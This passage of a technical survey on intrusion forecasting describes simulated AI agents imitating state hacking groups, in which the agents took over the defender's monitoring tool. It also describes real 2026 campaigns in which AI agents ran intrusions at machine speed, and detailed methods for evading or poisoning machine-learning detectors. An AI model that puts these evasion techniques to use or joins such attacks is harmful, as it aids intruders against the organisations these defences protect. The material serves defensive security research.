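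ADAPTD can block traffic out of a suspicious subnetwork, or evict the intruder by reinstalling the computers in every subnetwork. It evaluates eviction when the alarms are much more likely under an attack than on a clean network. It then draws possible positions of the intruder from the current belief and simulates the loss from continued blocking for each one. Each simulation covers the average time the intruder would need to reach the next subnetwork. A stage that the intruder leaves with probability 0.05 per period lasts 20 periods on average. ADAPTD evicts the intruder if the average loss from blocking exceeds the loss from a needless eviction.

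Kim and colleagues tested this in 200 simulated runs, each lasting 1,000 five-minute periods, or about three and a half days. One baseline collected all alarms centrally. Another, called diffusion, had the subnetworks share their full beliefs, and it performed so much worse that Kim and colleagues left it out of the later tests. A third replaced the likelihood test that triggers the simulations with a transformer trained to recognise unusual sequences. Costs are in the simulation's own units, with margins of error of about ±30.

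| Belief update | Trigger | Cost under attack, eviction only | Cost under attack, eviction and blocking | False evictions without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Likelihood | 535 | 523 | 22.0% |
| ADAPTD | Likelihood | 596 | 546 | 5.5% |
| Central | Transformer | 561 | 541 | 22.0% |
| ADAPTD | Transformer | 629 | 556 | 9.0% |

With blocking, ADAPTD's limited sharing performed only slightly worse than the central method, which collects every alarm, and the difference is within the margin of error. Blocking helped ADAPTD more than it helped the central method, because it gives a subnetwork that the intruder has just entered time to build up evidence from scratch. The likelihood test's advantage over the transformer is less certain, because their false eviction rates of 5.5% and 9.0% amount to only 11 and 18 cases in 200 runs.

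Each run covers only three and a half days, so if the 5.5% rate held all year, an organisation that nobody was attacking would reinstall its whole network about six times. The simulated alarms were very noisy, with false positive rates of 10% to 60% per period, so better detectors might reduce these unnecessary reinstalls.

The simulated intruder followed the same transition probabilities and alarm rates that ADAPTD used. The tests therefore show how well the method works when the defender's model is correct, whereas in the example of misleading silence the model was wrong. Kim and colleagues leave for future work the harder cases of an attacker who adapts to the defence and one who acts in several subnetworks at once.

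### AI agents imitating five groups

Transition probabilities learned from past intrusions are useful only if attackers keep behaving in similar ways. Analysts often also assume that each group has its own habits, so that identifying the group helps predict its next move. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce those habits. The agents, which ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, were given the MITRE profiles of five groups: Russia's APT28, APT29 and APT44, China's APT41 and North Korea's Lazarus.

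The agents attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and one on a pair of critical organisations in a military exercise. An AI defender had 30 minutes to secure each network before the attack began. Five profiles, two networks and two defender models made 20 experiments of about six hours each.

All five imitations began by scanning the target, looking for network services and guessing passwords. They differed only later, and only on the company network, where the agents got far enough for differences to appear. For example, the APT28 agent reused stolen password hashes, while the APT41 agent intercepted passwords as people logged in. In eight of the ten experiments on that network, the agents took over the defender's monitoring tool and used it to control other machines, a technique that was not in any group's profile.

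On the company network, between 55% (Lazarus) and 80% (APT29) of the techniques that Balassone and colleagues observed appeared in the official profile of the group the agent was imitating. This is only moderate evidence of a good imitation, since many groups use the same techniques. The agents also did not copy the groups' patience. Governments blamed the SolarWinds compromise on the Russian service that APT29 belongs to, and the implant in that attack stayed inactive for two weeks. The agent imitating APT29 was guessing passwords within hours, and none of the agents tried to hide its traffic or remove its traces in the usual ways.

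The network affected the outcome more than the profile did. The agents won all ten experiments on the company network, which had default passwords and few internal barriers, and none on the military network, where firewalls kept them at the edge. The scoring slightly exaggerates this difference, because two compromised machines counted as a win for the attacker on the company network but as a successful defence on the military one, where the break-in came after the defender's session had ended. The defender also affected the damage on the company network, where the agents took over an average of 4.6 machines against the stronger defender and 9.8 against the weaker one.

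These results suggest that an attack graph of the network may be more useful than the name of the group for early forecasts. The shared opening could make AI agents easier to predict than people, as long as the defender trains on recordings of agents. But the experiment used only one attacking model with one set of tools, so other agents might start differently.

Language models might also help with forecasting by reading the alarms and naming the likely next technique. Balassone and colleagues cite a system that extracts techniques from written threat reports with an F1 score of 82%. Extraction is easier than prediction because the report already describes what the intruder did.

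### Intrusions run by AI agents in late 2026

Real intruders adopted such agents in the second half of 2026. Many used ARTEX, an open-source program for authorised security testing that can direct a team of agents running on almost any language model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes a shift among the more advanced attackers from asking a model for help to having agents do the work. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) traces the October campaign to agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek and a second commercial model.

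That campaign targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, but CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes how a human operator directed agents that shared information, switched to another path when blocked, and avoided machines with security software. The agents issued over 1,500 commands an hour, more than 37 times the human rate, according to CrowdStrike figures reported by bangkokbiznews in *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026).

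Other investigators found similar speeds. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion that took under ten hours. *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (CraftedSignal, 2026) estimates that human testers would have needed about two weeks. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that some intruders went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

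The most detailed timeline comes from Microsoft's investigation of an attack on an internet provider, in which the intruder used a similar program called CyberStrikeAI. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports that the intruder was querying subscriber records within seven minutes of the first recovered command and had placed remote-control programs on three more servers within thirteen minutes. These timings exclude any earlier preparation. When the servers could not connect directly to the outside, the intruder set up another server as a relay within minutes.

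At this speed, a defender has very little time to use a forecast. With ADAPTD's five-minute periods, the intruder would have reached the subscriber records in the second period and the three other servers by the third. A shorter period would help only if the alarms arrived and the defender responded just as quickly.

Decipher also describes the attack as a set of overlapping tasks, with data collection, movement to other servers and relay setup under way at the same time. An ordinary hidden Markov model assumes that the intruder is in exactly one stage at a time. It could track every machine separately, but with three stages and five machines, that would raise the number of states from 15 to 3⁵, or 243. Agents that change their plans when blocked are also harder to model, because the defender's response then alters the transition probabilities.

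Other parts of the model may hold up better. In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, Vehent (2026) notes that the ARTEX campaigns automated familiar techniques, including the use of legitimate tools already on the victim's machines. Greig adds that ARTEX makes so many attempts that it sets off defenders' sensors, which would give a forecasting model more evidence. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) likewise found that the agents left distinct traces. But in DiMolfetta's *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (2026), Amazon executives say that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces. These accounts cover only detected intrusions, and quieter ones may look different.

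An intruder who breaks in quickly may also stay for a long time. KIberblick reports that Vapor Panda probably used the agents to gain more access in less time, not to pursue a new mission, so the group may still want to remain hidden for months. Such an intruder could pass through the first stages in minutes and then keep a quiet foothold for most of a year. An ordinary hidden Markov model fits this pattern badly because its transition probabilities are constant. If a foothold ends with probability 0.1 per period, it lasts ten periods on average, whether the intruder is busy or waiting. Splitting the foothold into an active stage and a dormant one would allow for both, but estimating the dormant stage's length would require records of intrusions that went unnoticed for months.

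## How attackers hide from a trained detector

Forecasting models get their evidence from alarms, so an intruder who keeps the anomaly score below the threshold misleads the forecast as well as the detector. Researchers have evaded many learned detectors this way, usually by making the attack look more like ordinary activity. The most striking results are against older designs, and results against newer ones are mixed.

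### Evasion as a constrained problem

Let *G* be the graph of events that an attack produces, *s*(*G*) its anomaly score and *τ* the threshold. The intruder looks for a change *T* to the attack such that

*s*(*T*(*G*)) < *τ*, and the attack still works

Without the second condition the problem would be trivial, because an intruder who does nothing raises no alarm.

Research on fooling image classifiers uses a different condition. In the standard form, which Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) set out in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, the attacker adds a change *δ* to an input *x*. The aim is to make the model's error as large as possible while keeping the change below a size limit *ε*:

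maximise error(*x* + *δ*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

For a picture, the limit on changes keeps the altered version looking the same to a person. The attacker can set every pixel directly because the pixels are the model's input.

An intruder can't set a provenance-based detector's input directly, because the detector computes it from the log of their actions. *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions* (Mukherjee, Wiedemeier et al., 2023) notes that a change in the actions can have a disproportionate effect on the model's input. The same action can also produce a different graph on another machine, or on the same machine at another time. But unlike someone altering a picture to fool an image classifier, an intruder doesn't have to keep the change small, and can add 100,000 events if nobody notices them.

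Many changes that evade the model in theory fail in practice. A change may depend on a program that is missing from the victim's machine, needs rights the intruder lacks, or briefly opens a window on the user's screen. Mukherjee and colleagues generated 211 candidate changes for two staged campaigns, and only 22 passed checks for such problems.

Goyal and colleagues restrict the intruder further, allowing them to add events and connect these to processes they already control, but not to remove any event of the original attack. This is realistic because stealing a file requires reading it and sending it somewhere, and both steps leave events in an intact log. The same intruder can usually also start harmless programs, open ordinary files and visit popular websites.

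Attackers could get around the restriction by deleting or forging log records, but that is a different kind of attack from mimicry. Heinzl and Nissl stress that mimicry can succeed while every record remains accurate, so a defender can protect the logs perfectly and still miss the intruder.

### From system calls to provenance graphs

Mimicry is older than provenance-based detection. In 1996, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues described a detector that learned short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. It slid a window of, say, six calls along a program's activity and raised an alarm at any sequence that was absent from its training data. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an intruder could insert calls that did nothing until every window matched a sequence from the training data.

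Suppose a detector checks calls in a window of two, and its training data contain "read, close", "close, open" and "open, write", but never "read, write". An attack that reads and then writes raises an alarm. If the intruder inserts a close and an open that have no effect, the sequence becomes "read, close, open, write", which raises no alarm because every pair appears in the training data. Other researchers repeated and extended this result and partly automated the search for suitable sequences. According to Goyal and colleagues, this cast doubt on a generation of anomaly detectors.

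A provenance graph links everything an intruder does back to the point of entry, so even a harmless-looking website visit has a suspicious ancestor. Detectors often lose this ancestry when they compress the graph. Unicorn's labels usually reach back only three steps, and ProvDetector, which looks for unusual paths through the graph, breaks up any path longer than ten. If a few intermediate processes separate the break-in from harmless-looking activity that the intruder adds as cover, the detector encodes that activity exactly as it would encode the same activity by a genuine user.

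### A summary the intruder can dilute

Detectors that judge a whole graph at once, such as Unicorn, compress it into a fixed-length summary. But the intruder influences the graph's size, and therefore how much of the summary the attack takes up.

Suppose an attack produces 20 unusual patterns in a graph of 100, or 20% of the summary. If the intruder then carries on with ordinary activity until the graph contains 10,000 patterns, the same 20 make up only 0.2% of the summary.

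The effect on the score can be large. If the ordinary patterns occur in their usual proportions and the odd ones never occur in normal operation, Unicorn's similarity measure depends only on the odd patterns' share *p*:

similarity = (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*)

In this example, the extra activity raises the similarity to normal operation from 0.67 to 0.996. A detector that tolerates a share *p* of odd patterns will accept an attack with *m* of them once the graph contains *m* / *p* patterns in total. An attack with 20 odd patterns therefore needs a graph of 2,000 patterns if the tolerance is 1%. A bigger attack needs more extra activity, but the formula sets no limit on the size of attack that can be hidden.

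The cover an intruder needs depends on how the detector builds its summary. StreamSpot, a detector from 2016, adds up the encoded patterns regardless of order, so almost any large amount of ordinary activity will do. Unicorn compares proportions at regular intervals, so the intruder has to imitate the usual mix of activity throughout the attack.

ProvDetector examines only the 20 most unusual paths in a graph, which should make it harder to dilute. However, an intruder can fill all 20 places by repeating a path that is rare but common enough in the training data for the model to treat it as normal. The detector then never examines the attack. Limiting the selection to 20 paths makes evasion easier here, because the intruder has the same number of places to fill however large the graph grows.

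### Five detectors, two collections of recordings

Goyal and colleagues tested these ideas on StreamSpot, Unicorn, ProvDetector, Pagoda and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. Long stretches of ordinary activity dilute the averages that Pagoda and the autoencoder use. Pagoda averages the rarity of events along each path and then over the whole graph, while the autoencoder averages the vectors of all the nodes.

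The first collection, made for StreamSpot, contains 100 recordings of one attack, in which a Firefox user clicks on a malicious link. These recordings contain only the attack and average about 28,000 edges, while recordings of ordinary use average about 295,000. In the second, DARPA's Theia recording, attackers also came in through Firefox, but the recording includes other activity and has about 4.8 million edges in total. The table shows roughly how many edges the researchers had to add before the attack went unnoticed.

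| Detector | StreamSpot recordings | DARPA recording |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Pagoda and the autoencoder also failed, though the researchers report results for these two only on the StreamSpot recordings. The evasion therefore succeeded on 100% of more than 100 attack graphs. However, 100 of those graphs record the same attack, and the evidence covers only two break-ins through one browser. It is still strong evidence of a flaw in the designs, because the researchers predicted from the encodings how each detector would fail.

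Even the largest addition, hundreds of thousands of events, only brought the attack graph up to about the size of an ordinary recording, so counting events would not have exposed it. In the DARPA recording, 80,000 edges were under 2% of the total. Imitating the usual proportions also reduced the number of added edges needed to evade StreamSpot on its own recordings from about 300,000 to 40,000.

Most of these experiments assume that the intruder can read the victim's logs and so knows what normal activity looks like. Reading the logs often requires administrator rights, which many APT intruders eventually obtain. A live test on a virtual machine compared intruders with and without access to the logs. The detectors, StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector, had learned from someone browsing two websites. An intruder who had read the logs visited the same two sites and evaded all three detectors.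 An intruder who knew only that Firefox was running visited other popular sites and also raised no alarm. Some of those visits appeared among ProvDetector's 20 most unusual paths, but an analyst who checked them would have found only web browsing.

The intruder did not need to know the detectors' exact settings either. Goyal and colleagues changed one important setting in each of the three detectors and retested their existing evasive graphs. The graphs still evaded detection, except for 14% that were caught under one setting of ProvDetector.

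Running several detectors together can help, because a change that hides an attack from one can expose it to another. When the researchers added the paths needed to fool ProvDetector last, StreamSpot and Unicorn detected them. When they added those paths first and then covered them with ordinary activity in the right proportions, all three detectors missed the attack. This test used only the DARPA intrusion, but it suggests that adding detectors gives less extra protection when they share a weakness.

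The researchers also tried RL-S2V, a general method that learns by trial and error how to alter a graph so that a classifier misjudges it. After seven days of training in each of several configurations, it had not evaded even StreamSpot, the simplest of the detectors. The tailored method took less than two seconds per attempt. The comparison put RL-S2V at a disadvantage, because its designers had tested it with a single change per graph and evading StreamSpot took tens of thousands. At its default settings, RL-S2V would have needed about 10,000 GB of memory to explore 100,000 changes. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a better learning method could succeed.

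### Replacing rare actions with common ones

Large additions to the graph are effective against a detector that summarizes the whole graph, but much less so against one that scores each event separately, because an odd event still gets a high score. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore changed the odd events themselves. Their system, ProvNinja, finds the rarest steps in an attack and looks for a more common way to reach the same result.

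It measures how common a step is by comparing it with similar steps by the same program:

regularity = (times program A did this to B) / (times program A did this to anything)

Suppose a spreadsheet program has started other programs 1,000 times, and only two of those were program B. Starting B then has a regularity of 0.002. If the spreadsheet program often starts program C, and C often starts B, the intruder can avoid the rare step by going through C. If C did nothing except start B, it would look odd to a detector that examines C's surroundings, so ProvNinja also adds the file and network activity that usually accompanies C. A person must still check that the altered attack achieves its purpose.

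The training data came from volunteers' everyday work on 86 Windows and Linux computers over 13 months. The test attacks were a staged intrusion into a company, a staged supply-chain attack and a collection of fileless malware, which runs inside legitimate system programs. The researchers tested five detectors. ProvDetector and SIGL examine paths. S-GAT and Prov-GAT are graph neural networks. S-GAT uses only the graph's structure, while Prov-GAT also uses names and addresses. ShadeWatcher scores individual interactions.

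The table gives the average recall against three kinds of attacker. The white-box attacker has the model and the defender's data. The black-box attacker can get verdicts from the model, but has to use DARPA's public recordings to judge what is common. The blind attacker has only those recordings.

| Detector | No evasion | White-box | Black-box | Blind | Blind, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
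| ProvDetector | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| SIGL | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| S-GAT | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Prov-GAT | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ShadeWatcher | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Random changes did not help the attacker, so the choice of replacement matters. Access to the detector's verdicts matters even more. The black-box attacker, who had that access, did almost as well as one who knew everything, whereas most of the changes the blind attacker worked out on public data failed against the real detector. Mukherjee and colleagues consider such access realistic because some security companies install trained models on their customers' computers, where an intruder can obtain a copy and experiment on it.

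Two of the figures are doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives black-box averages of 0.51 for S-GAT and 0.37 for Prov-GAT, which reverses their order but hardly changes the overall mean. More importantly, the recall figures for the two staged campaigns come from the full set of candidate variants, most of which an intruder could not have carried out. The 22 practical ones may be easier or harder to detect than the rest. But an intruder needs only one variant that works, and even a recall of 0.71 leaves many undetected.

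### Covering connections in a network

Network-flow detectors have a similar weakness, because an intruder on one machine can create traffic that changes how the model represents that machine. In the earlier example, Euler gave a low probability to a login from an accountant's laptop to a source-code server. If the laptop also makes a few well-chosen, ordinary-looking connections in the same period, the vector that represents it shifts, and the login's probability can rise enough to avoid an alert.

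Zhao and Hassan tested such covering connections on three detectors, Argus, Euler and VGRNN, with four datasets, using each detector's own threshold. Four of the 12 combinations had flagged no attack connections, so there was nothing to hide. In the other eight, they added covering connections to each flagged attack connection until it fell below the threshold. The additions also had to go unflagged. The table shows the percentage of flagged attack connections they could hide with a given number of additions.

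| Detector and dataset | Flagged | 2 added | 10 added | 20 added | 50 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus, LANL | 352 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGRNN, LANL | 371 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGRNN, CI-2017 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Euler, LANL | 407 | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Euler, OpTC | 1,059 | 31.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Argus, OpTC | 1,053 | 14.2% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
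| VGRNN, OpTC | 96 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% |
| Argus, CI-2017 | 145 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding two connections was enough for complete evasion in three of the eight combinations, and adding 20 was enough in six. One of those three results is based on only three flagged connections, but the other two, both from LANL, are based on more than 350 each. These counts are per attack connection, so hiding a long campaign would take more in total. But a few dozen extra connections would still be hard to spot among the millions that a large network produces.

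Argus resisted evasion completely on CI-2017 but failed after two additions on LANL. A detector's robustness can therefore depend on the network it monitors, so a defender can't infer it from the architecture alone.

An intruder needs special skill to choose the additional connections, though not to create them. Zhao and Hassan chose them using the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each input would alter the score. Calculating the gradients requires a copy of the trained model, so the figures show how easily a very well-informed attacker can evade detection. Someone without the model would have to train a substitute and hope that connections chosen with it also evade the original. Zhao and Hassan point to an earlier black-box attack on the LANL data as a sign that this is possible.

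The researchers could not apply the covering method to Pikachu or Anomal-E, two other network-flow detectors, because their released code has no suitable path for the attack to reach the score. This does not show that the detectors are robust. The method also does not apply to Zhao and Hassan's simple flow model, which has no graph encoder to mislead, but the researchers found that model vulnerable to another attack. They calculated the smallest change to each connection's numerical description that would bring its score below the threshold, measured in standard deviations of the training data. A change of two standard deviations cut recall by 78 percentage points on CI-2017 and by 60 on OpTC, but by only one point on Campus.

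That test altered the model's inputs directly, but an intruder may be unable to produce the same inputs with real traffic. When the researchers kept the description of the two machines fixed and changed only the history of contact between them, the typical change needed to hide a connection rose from 1.8 units to 7.7 on CI-2017. On Campus, 98% of the detected attack connections could not be hidden. Removing the graph encoder therefore replaces one weakness with another, and how serious the new one is depends on what the intruder can change in practice.

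### Attacks that see only a verdict

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives its attacker much less information than Zhao and Hassan gave theirs. The attacker knows nothing about the model, its training data or the measurements it uses, and can learn only whether a piece of traffic got through. The detector sits on the victim's internet connection and blocks traffic it classifies as malicious, so the attacker can probe it with harmless traffic that has the same packet sizes and delays as the planned attack.

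NetMasquerade has two parts. The first is a neural network trained on public traffic recordings to fill in missing packet sizes and delays with realistic values, much as a language model fills in missing words. The second learns which packets to alter. It receives a reward when the test traffic gets past the detector and a penalty for changing too much or damaging the attack. Across 80 combinations of attacks and six detectors, NetMasquerade succeeded more than 96.65% of the time, with at most ten rounds of changes to a flow. It even evaded a detector with a mathematical guarantee of robustness against earlier forms of evasion.

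The result is more worrying than the covering-connection test in that the attacker needs no copy of the model. But the attack depends on the detector blocking traffic automatically, and many APT detectors only alert an analyst. NetMasquerade also changes only packet size and timing, not which machines communicate, so it would not help an intruder evade Euler.

Ennaji and colleagues designed an attack to work without seeing the detector's verdicts. The attacker makes slight random changes to network traffic and watches for side effects in the detector, such as changes in its response time and its use of processor and memory. The attacker uses these to identify which properties of the traffic affect the detector most, then changes those properties. The method cut the recall of a single random forest classifier from 97% to 44%.

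An outsider can rarely observe the processor load of a company's detector, so the attack is less black-box than the paper suggests. Precision also fell from 97% to 48%, but if only the malicious traffic had changed, the missed attacks would have lowered it to about 94%. The experiment therefore seems to have altered harmless traffic as well, which an intruder usually can't control. NetMasquerade is better evidence that black-box evasion works, at least where outsiders can see the detector's reaction.

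### Tests on newer detectors

The detectors that Goyal and colleagues studied follow designs published between 2016 and 2021, and all of them score a graph as a whole. Goyal and colleagues predicted that detectors that score single nodes or edges might resist the attack, because extra activity elsewhere in the graph would barely change an odd node's score. Several more recent designs work this way, and their designers have since repeated the attack on them.

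*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) found that its detector, ProvFusion, still identified every malicious item it had caught before the added activity, with slightly more false alarms. *ProvAgent* (2026) ran the released attack code on DARPA's Cadets recording and also reports stable detection. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) tested SHIELD, which uses a language model to examine suspicious activity. With 4,000 added edges on Cadets, SHIELD found 14 malicious items instead of 15 and raised three false alarms instead of none. This test used far fewer edges than the 80,000 needed to hide the Theia intrusion from Unicorn, although SHIELD's designers argue that 4,000 is already excessive for an attack with only 161 items to connect them to.

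*Cutting the Fuse* (2025) was less favourable to detectors than some other newer tests. It added harmless-looking structures to attacks and found that some then evaded detectors based on graph neural networks. The additions also made it harder to locate the attack in the graph. Its designers deliberately kept only the examples that succeeded, so the experiment shows that evasion remains possible but not how often it happens. Zhao and Hassan describe the provenance-based detectors that Bilot and colleagues studied as still partly robust when someone alters the graph.

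The favourable results are limited because in each case the designers tested their own detector against an attack that Goyal and colleagues had built for a different kind of model. That attack works by diluting a summary of the whole graph, so it would be expected to fail against a detector that has no such summary. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* acknowledges this and leaves attacks aimed at finer-grained detectors for future work. ProvNinja gives some reason to expect such attacks to succeed, since it cut ShadeWatcher's recall by more than half even though ShadeWatcher scores interactions one at a time.

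Hand-written rules are harder to evade than trained detectors when an intruder adds extra activity, but easier to evade when the intruder alters the attack's own events. Goyal and colleagues point out that extra activity can't hide an attack from a system like HOLMES, because a rule that matches an event still matches it however many others surround it. Heinzl and Nissl cite an analysis of public rules written in Sigma, a common format for sharing detection rules, in which small changes to a command or a process's attributes evaded many of the rules.

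The covering-connection results for network traffic are recent, but the detectors they tested, Argus, Euler and VGRNN, are older. *IDSMorph* (2026), a November paper on a newer traffic detector, reports much smaller losses. Imitating the packets of normal traffic lowered the detector's performance by less than two points, and also copying users' patterns of interaction lowered it by less than three. The detector considers which services each user contacts and in what order, so traffic with ordinary packets can still look suspicious. Its designers accept that this evidence would disappear if an intruder imitated every service access they had observed. That would be difficult for an intruder who wants something the real user never accesses.

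## How corrupted training data weakens a detector

An intruder can weaken a detector by influencing the data it learns from, whereas evasion changes only the attack. If the intruder is already in the network when training begins, the model learns to treat their activity as normal, without any special effort on their part. An intruder who knows that a model is continually retrained can gradually shift what it accepts by feeding it slightly unusual activity. Someone who can add records to the training data can create a backdoor, which makes the model let through any attack that contains a chosen pattern. These attacks require different kinds of access, and a defence against one may not stop another.

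### An intruder in the baseline

*Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) notes that network anomaly detectors generally assume clean training data. Few organisations can be sure theirs is clean. In *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024) list an unnoticed campaign as one way attack traffic can get into the training set. Some spies stay hidden for more than a year, and a detector trained during that time would learn from whatever traces they left in the logs.

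The damage depends on how the detector measures distance from normal. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on sensor readings from a water-treatment test plant. They then added attack readings to the supposedly normal training data, equal to 1% to 10% of its size. At 1%, there were about 2,800 attack readings among 277,000 normal ones. The table gives results for seven detectors.

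| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | F1, clean training data | Largest fall in F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 readings in a row | 0.88 | 0.44 | 140 s |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with nearby points | 0.88 | 0.66 | 37 s |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 0.87 | 0.30 | 117 s |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 0.85 | 0.65 | 264 s |
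| One-class SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.81 | 0.07 | 17 s |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.5 s |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate the reading | 0.73 | 0.00 | 4.5 s |

A little contamination can badly weaken a nearest-neighbour detector. Once the training data contain five similar attack readings, the next reading from that attack has five close neighbours and gets a low anomaly score. With 1% contamination, the detector's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.34. PCA is less affected because it summarises the whole dataset in a few directions, which a small number of odd readings hardly change. The detectors that performed best on clean data were therefore often a poor choice when the data might be contaminated.

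The test may exaggerate the damage to some detectors. Most of the data was split at random, so two readings taken moments apart could end up one in the training set and the other in the test set, and some of the added attack readings may have been almost identical to those in the test set. This resembles the case of an intruder who repeats the same activity every day, but it is weaker evidence of whether contamination would hide a new stage of the attack.

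In other respects the test was easier than real use. Ozbek and colleagues set each threshold using clean, labelled data, which a company with an undiscovered intruder would not have. With thresholds like those of Orthrus and Velox, one malicious event in the supposedly harmless validation data could make the detector miss the whole attack. The test also showed PCA to be stable only when attack data was added without much planning. Ozbek and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Rubinstein and colleagues, in which carefully designed poisoning distorted PCA detectors in particular.

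Contaminated training data does not always hide an attack. NodLink still detected the information theft that began before anyone installed a detector. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the attack making up only a small share of the training data.

One defence is to make the model less able to learn the contamination. An autoencoder compresses each record *x* into a short code *z* and uses that to produce a reconstruction *x̂*. If the training data contain attacks, it may learn to reconstruct those well too. Nkashama and colleagues add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

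‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z* − *c*‖²

The new term pulls the codes towards a centre *c*, which the model also learns, and *λ* sets how strongly it pulls. Normal records should then form a dense cluster, with the rarer attack records more spread out. Nkashama and colleagues report that this model resisted contamination better than existing deep-learning detectors on public traffic data. However, they chose each threshold to give the best F1 on a labelled part of the test data, another advantage a company would lack.

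Training on a newly installed machine avoids the intruder altogether, but NodLink did far worse on the information theft when trained this way.

### Shifting a model that keeps learning

Retraining gives a patient intruder the chance to corrupt the model. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a simple detector. It keeps a running mean of the points it has accepted and raises an alarm for any new point more than a distance *r* from that mean.

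Suppose the detector tracks how much data a computer uploads in each session. The mean is 100 MB and *r* is 20 MB, so the detector accepts sessions of 80 to 120 MB. An intruder who wants to upload 180 MB at a time must first raise the mean to 160 MB, a shift of 3*r*.

The fastest method is to add points at the very edge of the accepted range. If the detector started with *n* points and forgets nothing, the first added point moves the mean by *r* / (*n* + 1), the second by *r* / (*n* + 2), and so on. Each point has less effect than the last because it is a smaller share of the total. After *i* points,

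shift = *r* × (1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)) ≈ *r* ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

Kloft and Laskov credit this result to Nelson and Joseph (2006). It is reassuring for the defender because the intruder needs *n*(*e*^(shift/*r*) − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the shift.

If the detector drops an old point whenever it adds a new one, the total stays at *n*. Each of the intruder's points then moves the mean by about *r*/*n*, however many came before it:

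shift ≈ *r* × *i*/*n*

The table compares the number of points an intruder would need when *n* is 1,000.

| Shift | Nothing forgotten | Old points dropped |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3*r* | about 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5*r* | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Real attacks may need a much smaller shift. In Kloft and Laskov's recordings of web requests, 20 kinds of attack lay 0.06*r* to 0.18*r* outside the accepted range. An attacker who supplied all the new data never had to add points equal to more than 35% of the original training set.

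Usually, other people's normal activity pulls the mean back. If the intruder supplies a fraction *ν* of the new points, each new point pushes the mean outwards by *νr*/*n* on average, while the normal activity pulls it back by (1 − *ν*) × shift/*n*. The two effects cancel out when

shift = *r* × *ν* / (1 − *ν*)

An intruder who supplies 5% of the data can therefore expect to move the mean by no more than about 0.05*r*, however long they continue. A shift of 3*r* would take 75% of the data. For the 20 web attacks, an intruder would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack predicted to need 15.2%, and it failed with 14% of the traffic but succeeded with 16%.

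Generating 15% of a busy website's traffic would be expensive and conspicuous. But an intruder who controls an employee's laptop may produce most of that laptop's activity, so this limit offers little protection if the detector keeps a separate model for each machine. A shared model would reduce the intruder's influence, but it would be less able to detect what is unusual for that laptop.

The limit also holds only if the detector keeps accepting all the normal points. As the mean moves, some of them fall outside the accepted range, raise false alarms and stop pulling the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose monitoring the false positive rate and, if it gets too high, restoring a safe version of the model and pausing its updates. With a maximum false positive rate of 0.5%, an intruder who supplies 5% of the data could shift the mean by at most 0.058*r*, compared with 0.053*r* if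 the detector accepted every normal point. To measure the rate reliably, the operator can hold back new data from the model for, say, 24 hours, though this delays its updates by a day.

### The conflict with concept drift

A detector that keeps all its past training data is hard for an intruder to shift, but it also adapts slowly to real changes. Suppose normal uploads move to a new level and an administrator approves all the new points. After 1,000 new points, a detector that also keeps 1,000 old points has moved its mean only halfway to the new level. A detector that keeps only the latest 1,000 points has adapted completely, but it is easier to poison.

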